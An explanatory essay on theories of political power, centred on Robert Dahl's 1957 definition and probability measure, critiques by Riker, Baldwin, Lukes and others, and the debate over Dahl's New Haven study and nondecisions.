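# Whether power is a matter of ability or of preferences: Dahl's influence test and Wagner's critique

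## The question and the terms it needs

In political science, power usually means some capacity of a person, group or state to affect what others do or how things turn out, but scholars agree on little beyond that. Robert Gilpin, a scholar of international relations, wrote in 1975 that the number and variety of definitions should embarrass political scientists (quoted in David Baldwin's *Power and International Relations*). One old disagreement is whether an actor is powerful because of what it can do or because of what the people involved happen to want. The discussion usually starts from Robert Dahl's 1957 proposal that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. R. Harrison Wagner published a critique in 1969. The argument has continued since, and in recent years it has extended to who controls AI systems.

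Ability and preferences give different explanations of a robbery. A gunman orders a shopkeeper to open a safe, and only the shopkeeper knows the combination. The shopkeeper prefers his life to the money, so he opens it. The gun seems to have given the robber power over him, but the outcome also depends on what the shopkeeper wants. If he were dying anyway and wanted the money to reach his daughter, he would refuse, and the robber would get nothing. If he wanted to live but the robber had no gun, he would still prefer his life to the money, but he would keep the safe shut.

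So the demand works only if there is a gun and the shopkeeper ranks life above money. Does the robber's power lie in the gun, then, or in that ranking? The robber changes the shopkeeper's options but not his ranking. Before the robber came in, the shopkeeper could keep both his life and his money, and now he can keep only one. Baldwin makes the same point about states. He writes that "threats do not work very well against masochists," and that calling weapons or money a "power resource" already assumes something about the values of the people the owner hopes to influence.

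On the ability view, power is what an actor could bring about, whether or not it wants or tries to. The robber had power over the shopkeeper because he was able to get the safe opened, and he would have had it even if he had changed his mind at the door. Someone who holds this view can grant that the shopkeeper's wish to live matters, as one of the circumstances that made the robber able to get the safe opened.

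On the preference view, power lies in how outcomes depend on what an actor, or those around it, want. The shopkeeper's ranking explains the outcome, and the gun matters because of that ranking. On this view, a full account of who wanted what, and how much, would leave nothing for the word "power" to describe.

Wagner holds the responsibility view, on which the robber and the shopkeeper opened the safe together, and saying that the robber had the power only assigns him responsibility for what they both did. The political theorist Steven Lukes (2012), in *Nobody to Shoot*, also ties power to responsibility, but he uses responsibility to identify the powerful, who are the actors one can reasonably hold responsible. So for Lukes, unlike Wagner, power is something an actor really has.

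### What came before Dahl, and who the two authors were

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power, in words that Baldwin quotes, as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever the basis of that probability. Much of the later dispute is already present in this definition. It refers to being in a position to do something, which sounds like an ability, and to a will, which is a preference. But the will is the powerful party's, and the other party's wants appear only as resistance. Because the definition allows any basis for power, a priest who could talk the shopkeeper into opening the safe against his inclination would have power as much as the robber has.

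Weber's definition of power includes the will, so it doesn't fit unintended effects well. When the United States Federal Reserve raises interest rates, it usually aims to influence the American economy, but the increase also affects borrowers around the world. Baldwin grants that Weber's wording makes intention important. But he argues that we can drop intention and keep the rest of the definition if we treat power as a kind of causation and then separate intended from unintended effects.

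Harold Lasswell, a political scientist, and Abraham Kaplan, a philosopher, instead defined power in *Power and Society* (1950) as participation in making decisions, by which they meant policies that carry severe sanctions. According to Baldwin, some scholars regard the book as the turning point between two views of power. Older writers on international politics had treated power as a possession, and measured a state's power by adding up its population, territory, wealth, armies and navies. After Lasswell and Kaplan, a growing number of writers treated power as a relation, in which A's actions at least partly cause a change in what B does, believes or wants.

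The older approach would only list the gun in an inventory. Baldwin objects to inventories because an asset in one situation may be a liability in another, just as the value of a hand of cards depends on whether the game is poker or bridge. Aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs, for example, are worse than useless when conventional bombs are needed and the crews have no time to reload.

Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, belonged to the relational school and credited Lasswell with a seminal influence on it. In his 1957 article *The Concept of Power*, he wanted to state the everyday notion of power rigorously enough for systematic research. In his 1961 book *Who Governs?*, he studied who had influence over decisions in the city of New Haven. The book set off a long quarrel in which Dahl took little part. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, describes him as more a target for his critics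 than a participant.

Wagner is professor emeritus at the University of Texas at Austin. According to the university, he has applied game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, to deterrence, crisis bargaining, the causes of war and economic sanctions. He also co-edited an anthology, *Political power* (Bell, Edwards and Wagner, 1969), in the year of his critique. Wagner later argued, in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), that a state does not gain political influence over a trading partner merely by depending less on the relationship than the partner does.

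### Distinctions

If the money had been lying in an open till, the robber could have shot the shopkeeper and taken it. He would have got the outcome he wanted without anyone doing his bidding. If instead the shopkeeper had obeyed but the safe had been empty, the robber would have made a man do something and got no money by it. A person can therefore have power over people without having power to bring about outcomes, or the reverse, and many writers give the two separate names. The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1995), in *Power*, calls them "power over" and "power to". Keith Dowding, a political scientist whose work Lukes and Haglund (2005) examine in *Power and Luck*, calls the ability to bring about outcomes, or help to, "outcome power". His "social power" is the ability to change other people's incentives deliberately for that purpose. Social power describes the robber well, since he changes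 the shopkeeper's incentives to get the money.

Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, showed how much the choice between measuring power over outcomes and measuring power over people can matter. He imagined three participants who have equal chances of influencing an outcome and no chance of influencing one another. He used the voting-power index of Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, which calculates each voter's influence from a body's voting rules, and it gives each participant a third of the power. Dahl's measure, which compares how likely one person is to respond in a certain way with and without another person's action, gives zero for every pair. Riker explained that some outcome always occurs, so a measure of power over outcomes always registers some power, whereas a group may contain no power of one member over another. The two quantities can even move in opposite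 directions, as in Riker's example of a group in which one member's ability to punish the rest leads them to combine against that member.

Holding power also differs from exercising it. A robber who walks past a shop with his gun in his coat has not exercised power. Whether he had power over the shopkeeper depends on what would have happened if he had gone in. Riker described power as potential cause. Dahl separated an actor's base, meaning the resources it can draw on to affect others, from the means by which it uses them, and called the base "inert". The robber's gun is a base, and his threat is a means. The scope of his power is what the threat can make the shopkeeper do, which presumably includes opening a safe but not falling in love.

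John Mearsheimer, a theorist of international relations, objected that on a view like Dahl's, power exists only when a state actually exercises control, so one can measure it only once the outcome is known. Baldwin replies that this is wrong, because a relation can be potential as well as actual. Estimating what a state could get another to do is difficult, but people do it. Every such estimate rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different, which nobody can observe directly. Claims about exercised power need a counterfactual too, since the shopkeeper might have been about to open the safe anyway. Some cases fall between potential and exercised power. If the shopkeeper sees a man with a reputation for robbery across the street and carries the money out to him unasked, the man has done nothing, but it would be strange to leave him out of the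 explanation. Political scientists speak here of anticipated reactions, in which people adjust to what an actor wants before that actor does anything.

Defining power is also a separate matter from detecting it. An operational definition is a rule for detecting or counting something in practice, and it can be wrong even when the concept behind it is sound. Dahl gave a counterexample to his own measure. He and two colleagues had ranked 34 United States senators by influence, using each senator's vote as a stand-in for what he had done before the vote, because no record of that existed. Under this method, a senator who never tried to persuade anyone, but always guessed which way the majority would go and voted with it, would rank at the top. Dahl called this senator the chameleon and remarked that in such a case the Senate has power over the senator.

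Dahl ended the article with a dialogue in which a strict "operationalist" proposes to give up the general concept of power and speak only of Power 1, Power 2 and so on, one for each method of measurement. The theorist in the dialogue answers that without the general concept, no one could see that the measurements are defective, or in what way. For example, without some idea of influence apart from votes, there would be no reason to think that the chameleon senator's place in the ranking was a mistake. The distinction between concept and measurement also matters in the dispute over New Haven. Baldwin holds that Dahl's best-known critics there attacked one of his six operational measures, the count of who succeeded in initiating and vetoing proposals, and hardly addressed his concept of power. Lukes rejects that reading.

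Preferences can enter an account of power as evidence or as part of the definition, and much confusion comes from conflating the two. To show that the robber had power over the shopkeeper, one has to show that the safe would otherwise have stayed shut. The shopkeeper's wish to keep his money is good evidence of this, but other evidence might do as well, such as his having already put on his hat to go home. Preferences are part of the definition in Brian Barry's account, which Lukes and Haglund report. Barry took power to be an actor's ability to shift an outcome from what it would otherwise have been towards what the actor desires. On that definition, a man who can only shift outcomes in directions he dislikes has no power, however much he shifts them. Dahl's 1957 measure did not depend on A's intentions, and he brought A's preferences into his definition only in 1976.

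Barry's definition also shows that the ability view and the preference view can overlap, since it makes power an ability and describes that ability in terms of a desire. The desire is the powerful actor's own, as it was for Weber, whereas the puzzle about the robber concerned the *victim's* desires. A definition may include either, both or neither. But Baldwin cites a warning from the sociologist Marion Levy that every element added to a definition increases the number of things that are true by definition. If being powerful already means being able to get what one wants, researchers studying a city cannot discover that its powerful people are able to get what they want.

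### A board of three

The robbery involves only two people, one of whom is armed. Many of the arguments about power concern committees, where the rules are written down and nobody makes threats. One example is a board with a chair and two members, Member 1 and Member 2. All three vote yes or no on every proposal. A proposal passes only if the chair and at least one member vote yes, and if it fails, things stay as they are. The rule does not specify who may make proposals.

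The chair can therefore block any proposal but needs a second vote, from either member, to pass one. The two members cannot pass a proposal without the chair, even when they agree. In the New Haven studies, "initiating" means getting one's own proposal adopted and "vetoing" means stopping someone else's, so the chair can veto alone but needs a member's help to initiate.

Riker used a voting body that works in the same way. Its three voters hold 50, 49 and 1 of the votes, and a simple majority decides. The voter with 50 needs the support of either of the others to win, and the other two together have only 50, which is not a majority. The voter with a single vote can therefore do exactly what the voter with 49 can do, which is another reason not to infer power from a list of resources.

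An actor is decisive when its choice determines the outcome, given everyone else's choices. Suppose that on Monday Member 1 favours a proposal, Member 2 opposes it, and both vote accordingly. The chair's vote then decides whether it passes. On Tuesday both members oppose a different proposal and vote against it, so it fails however the chair votes. The chair has the same vote under the same rules on both days, but is no longer decisive on Tuesday because the members' wishes have changed.

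## Dahl's definition of 1957

Dahl did not expect a definition to end the disagreement about power. He wrote that the word presumably refers to something, since so many people have felt a need for it. But he added that a thing with so many labels in so many cultures may really be many things, in which case the whole study of power would be a "bottomless swamp". He also predicted that any definition close to the ordinary meaning would be hard to apply, so researchers would substitute whatever they could observe, and their substitutes would differ. He still offered a definition, and treated power, influence and control as one notion.

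Dahl found the idea by comparing two people who give orders to traffic. A bystander on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do. If he concluded that he had power over them, most people would think him mentally ill. A policeman at a crossing where most cars go straight ahead orders them to turn, and they do. The bystander's drivers would have kept right anyway, but most of the policeman's would have gone straight on without his order. So, on Dahl's definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do.

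Dahl worked with probabilities and declined to say whether power is a kind of cause. He saw that if he said the policeman's order caused the drivers to turn and the bystander's order caused nothing, he would commit himself to a theory of causation, and philosophers had not agreed on one.

### What a claim about power must specify

The actors in Dahl's relation are people, or groups and offices made up of people, such as governments and states. Dahl thought the statement "The President has power over Congress" was true but not very useful without the base, means, scope and amount of that power. The President's base includes his patronage, his veto and his charm. His means of using it include promising a job or threatening a veto. The scope is the set of responses he can bring about in Congress, such as passing a bill or failing to override a veto. The amount is the probability of a response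 given the means used. In Dahl's example, if the President promises a judgeship to five key senators, the chances are nine in ten that the Senate will not override his veto. That probability applies only to that promise and that response, and another means, such as a dinner invitation, would have a different one.

Dahl added two conditions that he called obvious but useful. One is that A's act must come before B's response, if only by a little. He imagined a company whose top officials comply at once whenever the president announces a new policy. The president seems to run the company, but the head of sales had proposed every one of these policies to him first. A dated record of who took which position would correct the mistake, and Dahl thought such a record for the Soviet leaders would show a good deal about who was in charge. But proposing a policy first is little evidence of power if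 the head of sales proposes only what he knows the president wants to hear.

The other condition is that A and B must have some connection, or at least an opportunity for one. Dahl left "connection" undefined because he wanted the condition mainly as a practical filter. If two people had no way of affecting each other, a researcher can drop the pair.

Dahl's 1957 definition requires A to act first, so it does not easily cover anticipated reactions, in which B responds without any prior act by A, as when a shopkeeper carries his money out unasked. Dahl's 1976 revision made such cases easier to handle.

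### The measure M

Dahl's measure of the amount of power compares two probabilities. Call p1 the probability that B responds in a certain way if A performs a certain act, and p2 the probability that B responds in that way if A does not. The amount of A's power is then

M = p1 − p2

where the M stands for *Macht*, the German word for power.

Dahl's example is a student named Jones and a book, *The Great Transformation*. There is one chance in a hundred that Jones will read it over the holidays if his teacher never mentions it. If the teacher politely asks him to read it and the chance is still one in a hundred, M is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, so the teacher has no power over Jones's holiday reading by asking politely. If the teacher instead threatens to fail Jones in the course and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The two cases differ only in the means the teacher uses.

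In another of Dahl's examples, the Senate will vote to raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for the increase on national television, and with probability 0.1 if he doesn't. His power by this means, M, is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, though the increase will probably fail even if he appeals for it. M can therefore be well above zero for someone who usually fails to get what he asks for, and zero for someone who always gets it, as with the bystander and the drivers.

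The subtraction also bears on whether power is a matter of ability or of preferences, because it makes the amount of A's power depend partly on B's preferences. Dahl's definition does not mention preferences, but they help determine what B would otherwise have done. Suppose Jones had been fond of economic history and 90 per cent likely to read the book anyway. The same threat, raising the chance to 99 per cent, would now give an M of only 0.09. The teacher can still fail Jones, and Jones still fears it, but the teacher's measured power has fallen by nine-tenths because Jones was already inclined to read the book.

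The same is true of an actor under fixed rules, such as a voter on the board, where a proposal needs the chair and at least one of the two members. Dahl allowed the respondent to be a group, like the Senate in the tax example, so we can calculate each person's power over whether the board passes a proposal. Suppose all three vote independently and each is as likely to vote yes as no. If the chair votes yes, the proposal fails only when both members vote no, which has probability 0.25, so it passes with probability 0.75. If the chair votes no, it cannot pass. The chair's M is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. If Member 1 votes yes, the proposal passes whenever the chair also votes yes, which has probability 0.50. If Member 1 votes no, it passes only when the other two both vote yes, which has probability 0.25. Member 1's M is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, and Member 2's is the same.

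These numbers measure power over what the board does. M is zero between any two of the three people, as in Riker's example of three independent participants, because one person's vote does not affect another's.

The numbers also depend on the assumption of even chances. If each member votes yes nine times in ten, the chair's M rises to 0.99, because a yes from the chair now almost guarantees passage. Member 1's M falls to 0.05, because Member 2 will usually supply the second vote anyway. On the Tuesday when both members are sure to vote no, the chair's M is zero, although the rules have not changed. Someone who thinks of the chair's power as a standing ability will want to stipulate even chances and ignore what the members want, but Dahl's formula does not require this. It uses the probability of the response, which depends partly on the members' wishes.

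### Negative power

M reaches its maximum of 1 when B always responds if A acts and never responds if A does not. It reaches its minimum of −1 when B never responds if A acts and always responds if A does not. Dahl called values below zero negative power and illustrated them with a father who asks his son to stay at home on Saturday morning and mow the lawn. The son would stay at home if he were not asked, but he goes swimming whenever his father asks. Dahl remarked that people often said Stalin had negative power over American spending on foreign aid, presumably because Congress approved more of it when he was hostile.

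Riker described negative power as a reaction of spite and pointed out that A can exploit it. A father who knows his son will defy him out of spite can get his lawn mown by ordering him to go swimming. So a negative M still indicates an ability to influence, and only an M of zero indicates its absence. But the father can use his son's spite only if he knows about it. If he doesn't, his orders still affect what his son does, in a way he neither wants nor understands, and Dahl's measure includes that effect too.

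The measure M does not depend on A's intent, so the researcher has to decide which response counts as positive. This will often be the response A wanted, but it need not be. If the researcher counts the defeat of a bill as the response, and Congress is more likely to defeat bills in the President's programme, M is positive even though the President is failing.

### Why amounts of power do not add up to one scale

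Dahl thought comparing one actor's power with another's was the main problem. He held that differences in the actors' bases and means of power matter only as clues to the responses the actors can bring about. Those responses can differ in scope, in the number of people who respond, and in the change in probability. He knew of no satisfying way to combine the three.

Dahl compared his own power over students with that of the New Haven police. By holding an examination on a Friday afternoon, he could almost certainly bring ten students to class who would otherwise prefer to leave for New York or Northampton. The police could prevent about half of the students who parked near his office from staying past the legal limit. Dahl is more likely to get the response he wants, but the police may well affect more people, and attending an examination is not the same response as moving a car. He thought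 that we cannot say who has more power here unless we are willing to treat the two relationships as comparable.

The scope of two actors' power is hard to compare even when everything else is equal. Suppose Dahl can get his son to take a bath and brush his teeth every evening, and his neighbour can get his own son to bring him breakfast in bed. Dahl gets two responses and his neighbour gets one, but it is not obvious that Dahl has more power. A strict rule would say that A's scope is greater than B's only if it contains every response in B's and at least one more, but then most pairs of actors could not be compared. A looser rule would count responses within some broad category, but someone has to choose the category. The people who respond are also hard to compare, since getting 49 undergraduates to support federal aid to education is not equivalent to getting 49 senators to support it.

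Power is easy to compare when scope and respondents are the same. Dahl supposed there was a 0.6 probability that two-thirds of the Democratic senators would back the President's education proposals, whatever Dahl himself did. The probability would rise to 0.8 if Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, used all his skill to support them. Johnson's M is therefore 0.2 and Dahl's is zero. For all other cases, Dahl left comparability undefined and said that researchers must decide it according to their purpose.

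Dahl used this reservation against Floyd Hunter's well-known study of Atlanta. Hunter asked local leaders to suppose that a project needed a decision by leaders whom nearly everyone would accept, and to choose ten people from a list of forty to make it. He inferred from their answers that a small group at the top made the key decisions. Dahl objected that the question did not distinguish between decisions on local taxes, schools and attracting industry. The local leaders could have given the same answers whether a few people led on everything or different people led on different issues.

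### The senators and the chameleon

Dahl, James March and David Nasatir ranked 34 senators twice, once by influence over foreign policy and once by influence over taxes and the economy. All 34 had held their seats continuously from early 1946 to late 1954.

In principle, measuring a senator's power requires three probabilities: the chance that the Senate passes a measure when he works for it before the vote, the chance when he works against it, and the chance when he does nothing. His power as a supporter is the first minus the third, and his power as an opponent is the third minus the second. Adding the two cancels out the third probability and leaves the chance of passage when he is for a measure minus the chance when he is against it. This was convenient because Dahl and his colleagues had only roll-call votes, which do not show when a senator did nothing.

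They then compared the senators in pairs. To compare Walter George with William Knowland, they looked at the measures on which the two disagreed. If the Senate was more likely to pass a measure when George favoured it and Knowland opposed it than when the positions were reversed, George normally ranked higher. Of the 561 possible pairs, they tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for taxes.

Dahl found that the results roughly matched what people knew about the Senate. George came first on taxes and was near the top on foreign policy. Five of the six senators who had sat on the Finance Committee for five years or more were in the top third on taxes. But the two rankings differed considerably. Only George, Clyde Hoey and Burnet Maybank were in the highest group on both. Six of the twelve senators in the highest group on taxes were in the lowest group on foreign policy, including Harry Byrd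 and Eugene Millikin, who ranked near the top on taxes. A single ranking of "powerful senators" would have hidden these differences, which supports Dahl's insistence on stating the scope.

The chameleon would top such a ranking however much voting data it used. Suppose the Senate passes 60 bills out of 100. One senator works hard for 50 of them, and 40 of those pass. He works equally hard against the other 50, and 20 pass. His score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The chameleon votes for the 60 bills that pass and against the 40 that fail, so his score is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible. He also beats everyone in the paired comparison, because the Senate sides with him whenever he and another senator disagree.

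Dahl described a variant that he called the satellite, a senator who follows one powerful colleague. If Hoey had always voted as George did, he would have ranked as high as George without influencing anybody. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey did this, but the votes could not rule it out, so Hoey's place in the top group on both issues is weaker evidence of influence than it seems.

Dahl considered the conceptual problem easy to solve. A researcher who could watch senators before the vote would count the chameleon as doing nothing and leave his votes out. The practical problem remained because such observations hardly existed, even for the Senate, which keeps better records than most institutions. Macrae and Price (1959), in *Scale positions and "power" in the senate*, reviewed Dahl's concept and also stressed that power is difficult to define operationally.

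The conceptual problem is harder than Dahl allowed, because watching senators before the vote would not always be enough. A senator might make speeches and telephone his colleagues only for bills that he already knows will pass. The Senate would then pass every bill he works for. The bystander could do the same with the traffic by ordering the cars to stop each time he saw the light about to turn red. In both cases p1 is high and p2 is low, but the act changes nothing. Dahl excluded this possibility in the story of Jones by assuming that nothing else relevant had changed between the case with the threat and the case without it. The formula requires that assumption in every case, and the assumption amounts to the claim about causes that he had hoped to avoid.

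### Whether B has to act unwillingly

Dahl's definition requires that A get B to do something B "would not otherwise do", which is not the same as something B does not want to do. The drivers at the crossing may not care which way they turn. A teacher might describe *The Great Transformation* so well that Jones reads it with pleasure, and if the chance of his reading it rises from 0.01 to 0.99, M is 0.98, the same as under the threat. Many readers have nevertheless taken Dahl to mean that A has power when A makes B act against B's wishes. Riker, writing in 1964, already described M as measuring an ability to force others to do one's bidding. Some of Dahl's examples encourage this interpretation, since Jones reads under threat and the students would rather be in New York.

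Baldwin made this case at length in *Misinterpreting Dahl on power* (2015). He argued that Dahl's concept implies nothing about B's preferences, does not require compulsion and is not zero-sum, so A's gain need not be B's loss. Each may end up better off, worse off or neither, and M is the same in all nine combinations. Baldwin is right about the 1957 wording. Neither the definition nor the formula contains a term for what B wants, and adding one would exclude the teacher who persuades.

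Riker reports a definition by the sociologist Georg Karlsson that does include B's preferences. Karlsson measured A's power over B by the difference, as B values them, between the best and worst results A's choices can produce for B. If a student dreads failing the course but will not read the book whatever happens, Karlsson's measure gives the teacher considerable power over him, because the teacher can make him much worse off, whereas Dahl's gives zero, because the student's behaviour does not change. In Dahl's definition, B's preferences are only among the circumstances that affect whether B responds.

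In 1974 Lukes built something close to a preference into his own definition by requiring that A's power over B be against B's interests. Baldwin regards this as the most important difference between Lukes's concept and Dahl's. Lukes withdrew the requirement in 2005, giving seat belts, teaching and parenting as examples of power that can benefit B. In 2015 he returned to Dahl's article and objected that its concept of power was too broad. He granted that it covers both keeping issues off the agenda and shaping what people want, which critics had accused Dahl of overlooking. But he argued that it also covers accidental influence, so it could not be the concept that had guided Dahl's research in New Haven. He took Dahl's later revisions as a sign that Dahl himself had become dissatisfied with it.

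Lukes is right that the concept, as Dahl made it precise, includes unintended effects. Baldwin answers that the word "get" implies intent. A parent who tells a son to get a haircut means something done on purpose, and getting a congressman to support a bill is likewise no accident. This is a fair remark about English, and it may be true of the sentence in which Dahl introduced his "intuitive idea", but it is not true of his measure. The father whose son goes swimming did not intend that result, and nobody would say that he "got" the boy to swim, yet Dahl counted the case as negative power and said that intent was irrelevant to it.

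Whether that is a fault depends on what a concept is for. Lukes wants a concept to guide research and suggest questions. Baldwin replies that questions can come from anywhere, including love, hate and curiosity, and that a definition only has to pick out its object. He cites Dahl's 1991 argument that if we define power and interests separately, we lose nothing we could otherwise say about how they are related. The same argument works for intentions, since a researcher who cares only about intended influence can use Dahl's concept and set the other cases aside. It does not address Lukes's historical point that the research in New Haven may have relied on a narrower concept.

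Baldwin concedes that Dahl's 1976 revision was important. He regards the others, over six editions of Dahl's textbook *Modern Political Analysis*, as clarifications.

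## Dahl's test in New Haven, 1958 to 1961

A year after defining power, Dahl proposed a way to test claims about who has it. C. Wright Mills, a sociologist, had argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that the heads of big corporations, the government and the armed forces dominated the United States. Hunter had described a small group of business leaders who dominated Atlanta in much the same way. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), Dahl replied that neither man had examined a series of specific decisions to see whether the supposed rulers got their way.

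Lukes quotes Dahl's test for a ruling elite in the 2005 edition of *Power: A Radical View*. The supposed elite must be a well-defined group, and the researcher needs a fair sample of key political decisions on which its preferences run counter to those of any other likely group. If its preferences regularly prevail in those cases, the group is a ruling elite.

Dahl wanted a well-defined group because a vaguer claim can survive any evidence. If a city's visible leaders don't rule it, a believer can say that hidden leaders do, and if those don't either, that others behind them do. He wanted cases of disagreement because a decision that everyone favours would come out the same whoever had the power, just as the drivers kept right whatever the bystander told them.

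Dahl's test uses preferences only as evidence of power, though it can look like a version of the preference view because it examines whose preferences prevail. His measure M compares what happens when A acts with what happens when A does not, and a researcher cannot rerun a city council vote with the bankers silent. But if everyone else wanted a new school and only the bankers opposed it, the others' preferences are a fair guide to what would have happened without the bankers. If the school isn't built, the bankers probably stopped it, and their power is their ability to do so.

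An ability can go unused, and the test detects only abilities that people use. Mills wrote that whether his elite made decisions mattered less than the fact that it was in a position to make them. Lukes complains that Dahl's method in effect identified power with its exercise. That is true of the method, though a researcher can look for exercises of power without thinking that power consists in them. We usually find out whether someone can swim by watching him swim, but we can't find out this way if he never goes near the water.

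The test also works poorly for an actor who can only block. Suppose someone claims that the chair rules the three-person board, where the chair can veto any proposal but needs a second vote to pass one. Among the cases in which the chair disagrees with both members, the chair prevails every time if the members made all the proposals, never if the chair made them all, and half the time if each side made half. Whether the chair "regularly prevails" therefore depends on who makes the proposals, even under the same voting rule. A researcher would do better to record initiating and vetoing separately.

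Dahl repeated in 1958 that influence over one scope need not bring influence over another. *The role of power in social explanation* (Menge, 2018) compares power on this view to a disposition that shows itself in only one way. Lukes, by contrast, thinks power ranges over many issues, so that winning on one is some reason to expect winning on others. Dahl's caution applies equally to negative findings, since a group with no influence over schools may still have a great deal over taxes.

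### Three issue areas

Dahl tried the approach in New Haven, a city of about 160,000 people and the home of his university. *Who Governs?* opens with the question of who governs where nearly every adult may vote but wealth, knowledge and social position are unequally distributed. In 1957 the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 taxpayers, held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's real estate. Dahl wanted to know whether the same people held these different advantages and whether the advantages gave them control of the city's decisions.

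Until about 1840, a small patrician elite in New Haven had the wealth, education, social standing and public offices. Industrialists then took over the wealth and the offices, and later politicians from immigrant families won office because voters liked them. By the 1950s, Dahl wrote, the city had "dispersed inequalities", meaning that people who lacked one resource often had another. He thought this was far from both oligarchy and political equality.

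To find out who influenced decisions, Dahl chose three issue areas: urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' nominations for office. He and his assistants interviewed participants and reconstructed how the decisions had come about. For each decision, they asked who had successfully initiated or vetoed a proposal. Dahl called either kind of success direct influence and counted each actor's successes.

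In education, Dahl looked at eight decisions made between 1953 and 1959, according to *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, a re-study by Domhoff, one of the sharpest critics of Dahl's book. They included an eye-testing programme, new procedures for promoting teachers, and proposals to spend more on school libraries. Nearly all the successes belonged to people with official roles in the school system, above all Mayor Richard Lee and his appointees to the Board of Education. In nominations, party leaders chose the candidates for mayor. In redevelopment, the central figures were Lee and his aides, chiefly Edward Logue, who ran the programme.

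Dahl concluded that in each area only a tiny group had much direct influence, and most citizens had little or none. But citizens had indirect influence through elections, because elected leaders constantly considered what voters would accept. He wrote that leaders took the results of the 1945 and 1955 elections as a sign of what voters wanted or would tolerate.

Dahl then asked how leaders in different areas coordinated their policies. He rejected the idea that wealthy businessmen settled New Haven's affairs privately in their clubs and offices, as in Hunter's account of Atlanta, partly because none of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed had hinted at such a group. He thought that before 1953 each area had its own leaders, who mostly left those in other areas alone. Several leaders then bargained briefly as near equals, before Lee built what Dahl called an executive-centred "grand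 coalition of coalitions". The two political parties fought each other throughout. So Dahl did find one man, Lee, with influence in several areas, but Lee's position depended on winning elections and keeping his allies.

The count of initiations and vetoes was one of six operational measures of influence in the book, according to Baldwin. Dahl also studied what sort of people had held office over the city's history and how much the rich and socially prominent took part in its affairs. He listed 231 "Social Notables", whose families had attended a debutante ball, and 238 "Economic Notables", such as bank directors and large property owners. Only 24 people were on both lists. Notables were 27 times as common among participants in redevelopment as expected by chance, but they made up only a tenth of the participants. Dahl judged that most of these Notables sat on a committee that approved whatever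 the mayor proposed.

### Issues that nobody raised

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that a researcher who studies decisions will miss the power to prevent them. A group may use its influence over a community's values and procedures to keep politics to fairly safe questions. It then has power even if it never wins a vote, because dangerous questions never reach a vote. Bachrach and Baratz called this nondecision-making. They drew on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's idea that every organisation favours raising some conflicts and suppressing others.

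They applied the objection to New Haven's Citizens Action Commission, the committee of notables that, as Dahl had noted, never seriously opposed Lee's plans. They suggested that this might be a case of anticipated reactions. Perhaps the commission or the interests behind it were so powerful that Lee proposed nothing the commission would want to oppose, and so it never needed to veto anything.

Raymond Wolfinger, who had been Dahl's assistant and had spent a year watching Lee at work in city hall, gave the fullest reply. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) pointed out that the commission's silence was only a small part of Dahl's evidence. Lee had won over the commission's members, and by the early 1960s people in New Haven regarded it as under the mayor's control. This point about reputation is a little awkward for the pluralists, as scholars who shared Dahl's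 view came to be called, because they had criticised Hunter for relying on what people said about who was powerful. But Wolfinger's observation of Lee is better evidence than Bachrach and Baratz had for their suggestion, which they had not investigated.

Wolfinger's larger complaint was that nobody, including Bachrach and Baratz, had shown how to study nondecisions. The necessary facts are hard or impossible to collect, and he doubted that they would support sensible conclusions about power. In *Power and Poverty* (1970), Bachrach and Baratz defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger observed that by this definition a decision-maker seems to make a nondecision every time he wins. In their study of Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz counted the leading business association's support for racial integration as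 a nondecision because it helped keep middle-class and militant Black residents apart. If supporting integration and resisting it can both be nondecisions, it is hard to imagine a city without nondecisions.

But nondecisions could exist even if they are hard to find. Wolfinger's article is strongest as advice on research. He thought political scientists could study the effects of different voting procedures, for example, without calling them nondecisions. He may be right, but in saying so he concedes that such procedures affect who gets what, and a count of successful proposals leaves those effects out.

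New Haven is a plausible example. Peter Morriss, in *Power in New Haven* (1972), remarked that Dahl almost ignored the city's Black residents, and cited another critic who observed that none of the decision-makers of 1950 to 1957 seems to have been Black. By the early 1960s the city was quarrelling over busing and integrated housing, and later in the decade it had severe riots. (Lukes gives school desegregation as one of Dahl's three areas, but the area was public education in general.) We cannot tell from a count that stops in the 1950s whether someone had kept these questions off the agenda or nobody had yet pressed them.

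To decide between those possibilities, one would have to find people with a grievance and learn what became of it. Wolfinger quotes the political scientist Michael Parenti's rule that a researcher may call something a "non-issue" if many people feel deprived of it but lack the ability to force a confrontation over it. This seems workable, since people displaced from their homes by redevelopment could have said whether they objected, whom they told and what happened next. Wolfinger notes that Parenti did not follow up the rule in his own research on Newark.

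Silence is also poor evidence of who is being silenced. Wolfinger mentions a study of Seattle by Delbert Miller, who identified a "power structure" of big businessmen by asking people who was influential. Most of these men favoured a law against compulsory union membership, which Miller considered the most important issue of the time, but they were afraid to support it publicly, and it failed. A researcher who noticed only their silence might have concluded that they already had what they wanted.

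### Leaders who shape preferences

Under pressure from the pluralists, Bachrach and Baratz conceded that one can speak of nondecisions only where there is observable conflict, open or hidden. Without it, they said, one must assume that people really agree. Lukes questioned this assumption because an actor might have power over people precisely by getting them to want what suits the actor, which would leave no conflict to observe. He called this a third dimension of power, after winning open disputes and controlling the agenda, and thought that power was most effective when it was hardest to see.

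If Lukes is right, the 1958 test fails in the most serious cases. It needs decisions on which the elite and everyone else want different things. If an elite shaped everyone's preferences completely, the researcher would find no such decisions to test. Lukes is interested in a robber who could change what the shopkeeper wanted, so that the shopkeeper gladly handed over the money and later told the police nothing had happened.

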